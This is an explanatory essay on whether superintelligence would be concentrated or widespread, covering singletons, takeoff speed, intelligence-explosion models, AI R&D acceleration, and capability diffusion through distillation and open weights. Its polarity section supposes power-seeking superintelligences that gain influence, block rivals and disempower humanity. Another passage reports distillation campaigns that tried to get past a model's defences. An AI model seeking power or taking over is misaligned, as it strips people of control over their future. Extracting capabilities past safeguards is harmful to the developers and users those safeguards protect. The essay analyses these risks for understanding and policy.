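# Concentrated or widespread superintelligence, and the economic and political effects of its reach

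## What it means for a superintelligence to be concentrated or widespread

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one. The strongest AI models of late 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fall short of the best human researchers at inventing new methods. A growing number of developers want to build a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists specialised start-ups, Meta and Alibaba among the firms that openly aim to do so.

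If someone builds a superintelligence, it might be the only one, controlled by a single company or government. Rivals might each have their own within months. Almost everybody might become able to build one, or a single owner might rent one system to billions of customers. These outcomes would differ in prices, wages, the balance of power between countries, and how safe people are. People use "concentrated" and "widespread" for all of them, often without specifying what is concentrated.

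The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and works best on jobs that split into parts they can do at the same time. Its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, compares these forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Bostrom thought that any of the three could lead to the other two, so that in the long run they could all do the same work.

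The collective form of superintelligence bears most on the question of who controls it. If ten thousand competing firms ran a million copies of one model between them, each copy about as able as a good engineer, the copies might together out-produce the rest of humanity. But copies that serve competing owners do not act together, and KatjaGrace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7* that such an AI may not be a "strategic unit". Different parties would each control some of it, as usually happens with new technologies.

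### The four parts of reach

A technology's reach has four parts: how many actors can build it, who controls it, who may use it, and how much people use it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) makes similar distinctions, introducing separate indices for building frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), for infrastructure and for use.

The people who build a superintelligence can be a different group from the people who control it. Well over 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and almost none of them had any say over where the bombs fell. Bostrom made the same distinction for AI, between the size of the group that works on a project and the size of the group that controls it. KatjaGrace adds that the people who run an AI company need not be the people who direct the AI, because the company may sell versions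 of it to many organisations, each adapted to its buyer's goals. In some sense that AI has taken over the world, but it acts on behalf of much of society.

A country can also lead in building AI without leading in its use. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the share of working-age people who used AI in the first quarter of 2026 at 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. By Microsoft's count, nearly four billion people lack the basics they would need to take part in an AI economy, so a product open to everyone may still fail to reach about half the world.

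Four technologies, scored roughly as narrow, middling or wide on each part, come out very differently:

| Technology | Who can build it | Who controls it | Who may use it | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Narrow: nine states have arsenals | Narrow: each government commands its own | Narrow: those governments | Narrow: two bombs in war, both in 1945 |
| Electricity | Wide: utilities almost everywhere, and households with solar panels | Middling: usually one network in each area, thousands worldwide | Wide: anyone with a connection who pays the bill | Wide: constant, for about nine people in ten |
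| A web search engine | Narrow: a handful of firms index the whole web | Narrow: one company | Wide: anyone online, except where a state blocks it | Wide: up to billions of searches a day |
| A 2026 frontier model | Narrow: a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese | Narrow: usually one company | Middling: the public for most versions, approved customers for some of the strongest | Wide: up to a billion people or more |

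Nuclear weapons are narrow in every column, yet nobody has a monopoly on them. The last column also understates their effect, since a missile that is never launched still deters other states. Electricity is nearly the opposite. Most households depend on a single local network, but no company or state controls the world's supply.

Search engines and frontier AI models are alike in that few firms can build them, one company typically controls each one, and enormous numbers of people use them. They differ in who gets access. AI developers sell most of their models to the general public but keep some of the strongest versions for approved customers, a practice known as restricted release, which has no real parallel in web search. A billion people may use a frontier model without any of them having a say in what it does or who else gets it. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters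 for anyone to download and run. Control of such an open-weight model passes to everyone who has a copy, but the number of firms able to train the next one hardly changes.

A superintelligence need not stay in the frontier model's row. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology to society at large, because it is more useful when people deploy it at a larger scale. Katja Grace doubts that the owners will face a strategic choice, since either selling or hoarding will be obviously better in the circumstances. A lone inventor of writing might reasonably have seen it as a route to power, but would probably still have been wrong to hoard it. Christiano allowed an exception for war, when a seller must weigh the gains against the danger of arming an enemy. That exception looks large for a superintelligence,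 because the system would help with nearly everything armies do. A government that took the military uses seriously might push it towards the nuclear row, with a handful of permitted users, however much its maker could earn by selling it.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

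Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a dictator, a machine and a democratic world republic. Two other examples have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and those values, together with the people who hold them, would then count as the single agency. Or a moral code might spread across the world. If the code tells its followers to favour one another over outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining, and the code keeps spreading until everyone follows it. The code is a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide.

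A singleton can also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may make its decisions. A superintelligent machine in that position might only keep the peace and enforce a few background rules, so that people hardly noticed it. All versions of a singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Bostrom bases his case for a singleton on that ability, but he also warns that a whole civilisation could go bad at once.

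A singleton, meaning one seat of final control, is different from a small group's capture of the future. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) notes that many people might shape a singleton's decisions together, or narrow interests might, and that a person could consistently oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. How many people have a voice in the singleton's decisions and who may use the AI are separate questions from whether there is one seat of final control.

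One way to arrive at a singleton is through a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor might have the advantage and never use it. A partial example, from Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, is the early Cold War, when the United States alone had atomic weapons and practical means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and missiles. It is doubtful that the early American arsenal could have won control of the world, so the case is a clearer example of restraint than of a decisive advantage.

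Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage too broad to apply and adds willingness to it. Under this narrower definition, an actor has such an advantage only if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. Whether a weapon gives a decisive advantage then depends on who holds it. A germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity and spared a chosen few might give one to a terrorist group, but no democracy could use it. The revision makes the term easier to apply to a particular weapon, but it also makes the term depend on political will, which outsiders can hardly observe and which may change with the next election.

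In a unipolar outcome, one actor holds decisive power after superintelligence, and in a multipolar outcome, several rivals do. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's notes on multipolar worlds, describes a multipolar outcome as one where no single agent takes over the world. Such a world may arise on its own, or because people aim for it for safety reasons.

Some arrangements can be called either concentrated or widespread. Suppose the nuclear powers agree to build one superintelligence together, in one data centre under constant inspection, and to share command of it. The forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classes this as multipolar, because no nation has a decisive advantage over the others. Pimpale regards an enforceable treaty of much the same kind as giving the participating leaders a decisive advantage jointly, and by Bostrom's definition the arrangement could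 well be a singleton. These classifications differ only in whether they count nations or seats of final authority, but the difference can make two forecasts look opposed when they describe the same world.

### The polarity problem

The polarity problem is the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one power-seeking superintelligence exists. Power-seeking here means that the system works to gain and keep influence over the world as a means to its other goals. This condition excludes the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. It also excludes worlds in which such systems only carry out their owners' instructions, because the owners would then be the powers to count. The first power-seeking superintelligence would have a reason to stop others from catching up. Whether it could do so depends on how soon the next one arrives and how quickly that one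 can defend itself.

Expert opinion divides along similar lines when the actors are states. Amadori and colleagues sort published views into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, a unipolar outcome with humans in charge. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that people do without enabling any one actor to prevail over all others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. That outcome could be unipolar or multipolar, since one system might take over suddenly or many might displace people gradually. Many experts hedge between these positions. Among those who don't, the economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the most vocal advocate of the multipolar view, according to *Superintelligence 17*.

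Few numerical estimates exist, and those in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* are one writer's guesses, but they show how much the odds depend on the risk of existential catastrophe (the destruction or disempowerment of humanity). The essay puts the chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome at two in three, and for a multipolar one at one in three. It estimates that a unipolar attempt avoids catastrophe only a quarter of the time, because a race for sole control leaves little room for safety work, and that a multipolar attempt avoids it three quarters of the time. The chance of a unipolar outcome is therefore 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent, and the chance of a multipolar one is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent is the chance of catastrophe. Among the worlds that escape catastrophe, 40 per cent are unipolar. That figure does not answer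 the polarity problem, because the essay counts every world in which AIs have disempowered humanity as a catastrophe, whether one AI rules it or many do.

In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. But this may take a very long time, and the singleton could be a democratic federation or the result of a conquest. One could therefore agree with him and still expect several rival superintelligences in the first decades.

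What happens in those decades depends first on the lead, which is the time a follower needs to match what the front-runner can do now. The longer the lead, the longer the first developer has no rivals. The number of rivals then depends on how far the ability to build such systems spreads through published ideas, staff who change employers and stolen files. Whoever controls a system decides who can use it, unless a government takes over that decision. How much those people use it depends on how many copies the available computing power can run and on how quickly firms and households find work for them. Most of the effects on prices, wages and the balance between countries come after people have put the system to use. A disarming military strike could come much earlier, as a direct result of the lead, before anyone outside the project had access.

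## Whether the first developer would pull ahead of everyone else

A developer with a six-month lead can do now what its nearest rival will be able to do in six months. The size of that advantage depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is slow, the two developers have nearly the same system, but if the field changes fundamentally every few weeks, the rival's best system may be unable to compete with the leader's.

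Suppose ability doubles every D months, and the follower takes the same path as the leader, L months behind. The leader's ability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times as able if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as able if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
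|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

So a front-runner can end up far ahead without adding a day to its lead, as long as everyone speeds up together.

In practice, a leader whose AI does its research may extend its lead, and a follower who can copy may shorten it. The apparent size of the lead also depends on how ability is measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the best models' effective training compute, which counts better algorithms and later refinements as if they were extra chips, grows more than thirtyfold a year. That is a doubling every two and a half months, so a six-month lead was already worth a factor of more than five. But developers six months behind in 2025 were not helpless, so this ratio overstates the gap in what people can do with the systems. The paper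 also predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow, so a huge advantage in thinking would carry over only partly to those slower fields.

### Local or worldwide takeoff

The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

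Evolution built human brains, and human brains built science, but scientists could not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program could use each improvement to make further ones. He thought this process would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth at a pace humans could follow would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each fission sets off slightly fewer than one further fission on average, and runs away if it sets off slightly more. The first project past that threshold might overtake everybody else in weeks or less.

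Hanson had argued from the long-run record that the world economy might one day double every few months or even weeks, but he disputed the idea that such growth would happen in one place. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from an enormous stock of knowledge and skills, and less from clever design. That stock builds up across many firms that trade with and copy one another, so a project that cut itself off would fall behind the ones that shared. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s deliberately built computer tools to help it build better computer tools. The laboratory invented the mouse but did not gain a dominant position.

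Events since then look more like Hanson's picture. Several developers have reached similar abilities within months of each other, using similar methods and vast amounts of data. But Engelbart's tools helped human inventors, while Yudkowsky was talking about machines that replace them, which no developer has yet built.

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time separating rival projects. To estimate that separation, he looked at twentieth-century technology races. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, and the United States needed about four months to match the first Soviet satellite. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other has begun. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the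 same time and none will get far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely, which is why he took the possibility of one project dominating so seriously. He also expected the gap between projects to grow at what he called the crossover, the point when a system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do.

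Paul Christiano drew the opposite lesson from much the same reasoning. Without very fast change, he saw little reason to expect AI to spread differently from other new technologies. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That figure may be too high, since a project could gain power without outproducing everyone at everything. He allowed for one quicker route, in which the ability to do AI research suddenly goes from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then end up with 90 per cent. He thought this would happen only if the change took people by surprise. It is hard to see how the change still could, now that investors have paid $81 billion for shares in one AI company, Anthropic, in a single sale.

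In 2018, Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as a world in which output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be much faster than recent growth, at which a doubling takes more than two decades. His timelines have since become much shorter. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. Christiano argues that rapid change is what would allow one project to dominate.

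### A slow takeoff with one winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought that even Christiano's original picture allowed for a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage, if it chose to, at 30 per cent or more.

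Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships soon became obsolete too. If events run ten to a hundred times as fast, thirty years of change would take from three years down to under four months, so a lead of that length should be enough to beat the rest of the world.

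Kokotajlo argues that one project could get so far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, every project produces innovations and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Each can use everything public plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets leads. The other projects know far more between them, but none of them can use what the others are hiding.

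Suppose, in this model, that the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader keeps another 12 to itself and the runner-up keeps another 10. After three years the leader can draw on 336 and the runner-up on 330. The gap widens every year, but it is less than 2 per cent of either total. It can become decisive only if having more innovations speeds up the production of new ones. Kokotajlo expects this effect, and says that adding it to the model would make the gap grow very quickly.

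To stay ahead, the first developer would also have to keep its methods secret. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would speed up tenfold along with the technology, because the staff would still be people working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years to build its bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than in a laboratory. Developers that had fallen behind would not easily pool their work, since AI progress depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. If they managed it, their coalition would be another project that might win.

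The historical argument is the weakest part. No great power of the industrial age got thirty years ahead of the others, so the naval examples show what such a gap would do but don't make one more likely. In Kokotajlo's story, the leader starts a year ahead and slips to six months, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At ten to a hundred times the old speed, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Reaching thirty years takes a sixtyfold speed-up, so the story works near the top of the range or if the pace has by then exceeded it.

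### When AI research feeds on itself

The whole argument therefore depends on how strongly better AI speeds up the development of better AI. Worldwide research effort currently grows by less than 5 per cent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. AI's total cognitive output is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's, but it is still too small to make much difference to the combined total. Once it rivals humanity's, the combined total will start growing at something like AI's rate.

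If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, but good ideas also get harder to find, so progress may not keep accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought summarise the balance between these two effects in a single parameter, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research effort on it doubles.

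Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is exactly 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency, and so doubles the AI workforce. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but twice as many workers do it, so it takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce grows by more than the required work, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the required work grows by more than the workforce, and progress slows. In general, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

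If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about eight days when r is 2, about two months when r is 1.2, and more than seven years when r is 0.7. When r is above 1, the doubling time D in the lead formula shrinks as the leader advances, so a constant lead in months produces a growing gap.

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 0.4 to 3.6 when AI can do all the research, with a middle value of 1.2, which favours acceleration but doesn't rule out the opposite. From these estimates, they think there is about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. If ability doubles once a year beforehand, then at three times that pace a developer six months ahead would have 2.8 times its rival's ability, and at ten times the pace it would have 32 times.

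Software can't improve forever on the same chips. As it nears the limit, the returns to software research (r) fall and the follower catches up. If both developers face the same limit, the leader's large advantage lasts about as long as its initial lead, unless it uses that time to stop the follower. Even a very fast intelligence explosion might give the leader an overwhelming advantage for only a few months.

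*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two limits that could slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Developers need months to train a new system from scratch, however fast they find improvements. Many improvements also need expensive experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson think developers could get around both limits. For example, a more efficient training method allows a shorter run instead of a bigger one, and developers can try many ideas at small scale first. Researchers disagree about whether small experiments reliably predict large results, and the answer could easily decide whether the loop speeds up at all.

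Who benefits also depends on the kind of feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a loop in software alone, a loop that also includes chip design, and a "full-stack" loop that adds chip manufacturing. One company could run the software loop inside its own data centres, so they expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. A full-stack loop needs factories, machinery and suppliers in many places, so it would spread the gains across more countries and industries. It would probably also start more gradually.

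### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also held about fifteen interviews with key staff.

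*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. An index that combines many benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

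Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Whatever its motive, Anthropic is keeping its innovations to itself, much as Kokotajlo's model assumes a front-runner would.

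Doubling the pace of progress widens the lead only modestly. If ability doubles every six months instead of every twelve, a three-month lead grows from a factor of 1.2 in ability to 1.4. The alarming part of the report is the prospect of further acceleration. thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR did not measure r. The acceleration it saw came from people and AI working together with a growing supply of chips, which doesn't show how AI would do alone with a fixed supply.

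Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, rather than by working on its own. This is far from the fully automated research that the r model assumes. While people still have to supply the new ideas, faster coding and analysis can shorten only the parts of the work that aren't waiting for those ideas.

METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders may notice such a change late, because they see only the models a company releases and cannot run them on the same scale. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi also quotes, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as the public does.

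### How long present leads are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If ability doubles once a year, a lead of six to twelve months makes the leader 1.4 to 2 times as capable. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 to 4,096 times as capable.

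These gaps stay short partly because followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow closely on American work. A leader that published less and released its models later might roughly double its lead without innovating faster. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

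Comparisons of released models can also understate a lead, because developers keep stronger systems private for a while. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. A developer that withheld such a system from customers but kept using it for its own research might still pull ahead in ability, though it would lose sales.

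On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the system's behaviour match human intentions). He called the delay substantial, given how small the gap is between the American companies. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing for the share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so its author believes that the schedule did change.

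The delay applies only to Anthropic, so its rivals can keep training. Six weeks can therefore be a large share of one company's lead but do little to slow the field.

At the current pace, a developer that paused for six weeks would lose fairly little ground in ability. If ability doubles once a year, the developer would fall behind by about 8 per cent. If ability doubled every month, it would fall behind by a factor of 2.6. The same pause would therefore set a company back much further in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when the reasons for caution would be strongest.

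## How the ability to build advanced AI spreads to other developers

Followers can stay close to a much richer leader because they don't have to discover everything themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu's best models trail the American ones by only months. Followers learn from published ideas, staff who change jobs, and the outputs of rivals' models. They can also get a model's weights (its trained parameters) if someone steals them or the developer gives them away. Training also keeps getting cheaper.

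### Ideas, people and outputs

Developers can learn a method from published research, but they must still turn it into a working system. Sometimes the most useful thing they learn is that a method works at all. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several rivals released similar models within months, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

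Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from their rivals' work. The leaders also publish much less now. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. The paper suggests that by then efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees switching companies.

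A researcher who changes employer brings knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which promising ideas failed. The new employer can use it at once if it has enough chips. Companies can do little to stop people leaving except pay them more, which favors the leading companies. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Bostrom expected the need to hire talented young researchers to limit secrecy, because they want to publish and become known. High pay seems to have weakened this effect.

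Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These are one company's figures about its competitors, but Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese firms in September.

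Epoch AI finds the evidence on distillation patchy and guesses that it lets a follower reach similar ability with several times less computing power. The copy's ability depends heavily on its size. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model of roughly the same working size scored 72.6 per cent and one about 25 times smaller scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation can't replace the long trial-and-error training that teaches a model to reason across many kinds of task, so the follower still has to do that itself. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judges that distillation from Claude clearly helped Moonshot's large Kimi K3 model but doesn't come close to explaining all of its ability.

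A leader can block distillation by guarding its strongest models or by not selling them. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the weaker Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. Governments and developers can also bar foreign firms from hosted models. Distillation can only pass on what the leader sells, so a follower that relied on it entirely could approach the leader's public model but not overtake it.

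### Weights, stolen or given away

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole system at its present ability. The thief pays nothing for training and can run the model immediately, given enough chips. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Good security can prevent theft but cannot recover weights that have already been stolen. The weights do not include the training data, methods or staff, and a thief without these cannot easily build the next version. If ability doubles every three months, a stolen model has a quarter of the leader's ability six months after the theft.

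Releasing a model's weights openly gives everyone the same legal access to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies or take the model back, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Recipients still can't easily train the next model. The software non-profit Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with full information about the training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download the largest models can't run them either. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips, so smaller users have to rent it from a hosting company.

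Developers can choose whether to release their weights, and some have changed course. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company seemed to be backing away from them. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success. One capable developer that keeps releasing its weights is enough to supply everyone else, so the leading developers can't stop the spread by agreeing among themselves to withhold theirs.

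### Falling cost and the largest spenders

Training costs would fall even if every laboratory kept its secrets, because chips improve and developers find better algorithms independently. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues modelled how falling costs affect developers with different budgets. In their model, the number of computing operations a developer can buy depends on the price of chips, and the performance those operations yield depends on the algorithms. The performance that a given sum buys, called "compute efficiency", rises over time.

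As efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect). The largest spenders benefit from this too, so they have already surpassed their earlier performance by the time smaller developers match it.

Suppose that chips give twice as much computing per dollar every two years and that better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, the rates that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips and image recognition. Training then becomes about 3.6 times cheaper each year. If one company spends $1 billion on a training run that produces a new ability, such as designing working drugs, the same run costs about $280 million a year later and about $79 million after two years. A company with a budget of $100 million can afford it after about 22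 months, and a university group with $1 million after nearly five and a half years. But if the first company keeps spending $1 billion per run, it can train with the equivalent of ten times the original run's computing by the time the second company can afford that run, and a thousand times by the time the university group can.

The leaders are also increasing their spending, which Pilz and colleagues reported was doubling every two years. If the first company doubles its spending over two years while the second stays at $100 million, the second will then need another 28 months, instead of 22, to match what the first can do at that point. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms to themselves and design their own chips, which would widen the gap further.

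Developers who are behind catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from a better one. In trading or litigation, a small advantage over an opponent can be very valuable. How long a lead in superintelligence would matter therefore depends partly on what the system is used for. A better system adds little once existing ones are good enough to keep a company's accounts, but a better system for defeating an enemy's missiles may always be useful.

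In the example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 22 months behind if falling cost were the only channel, and still a year behind if training became ten times cheaper every year. In practice, developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power are only a few months behind. Copying and distillation probably explain much of the difference. But Epoch AI doubts that they can fully make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

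### How far behind open-weight models are

Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this with an index of general ability, and Epoch AI used its own index. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's tests, and AISI used tasks and simulated networks it had built. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports an estimate from the American standards institute NIST.

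| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | The best open models since January | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of task completed | The best open models | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 |
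| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu, China) | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | NIST, in The Straits Times, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, China) | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |

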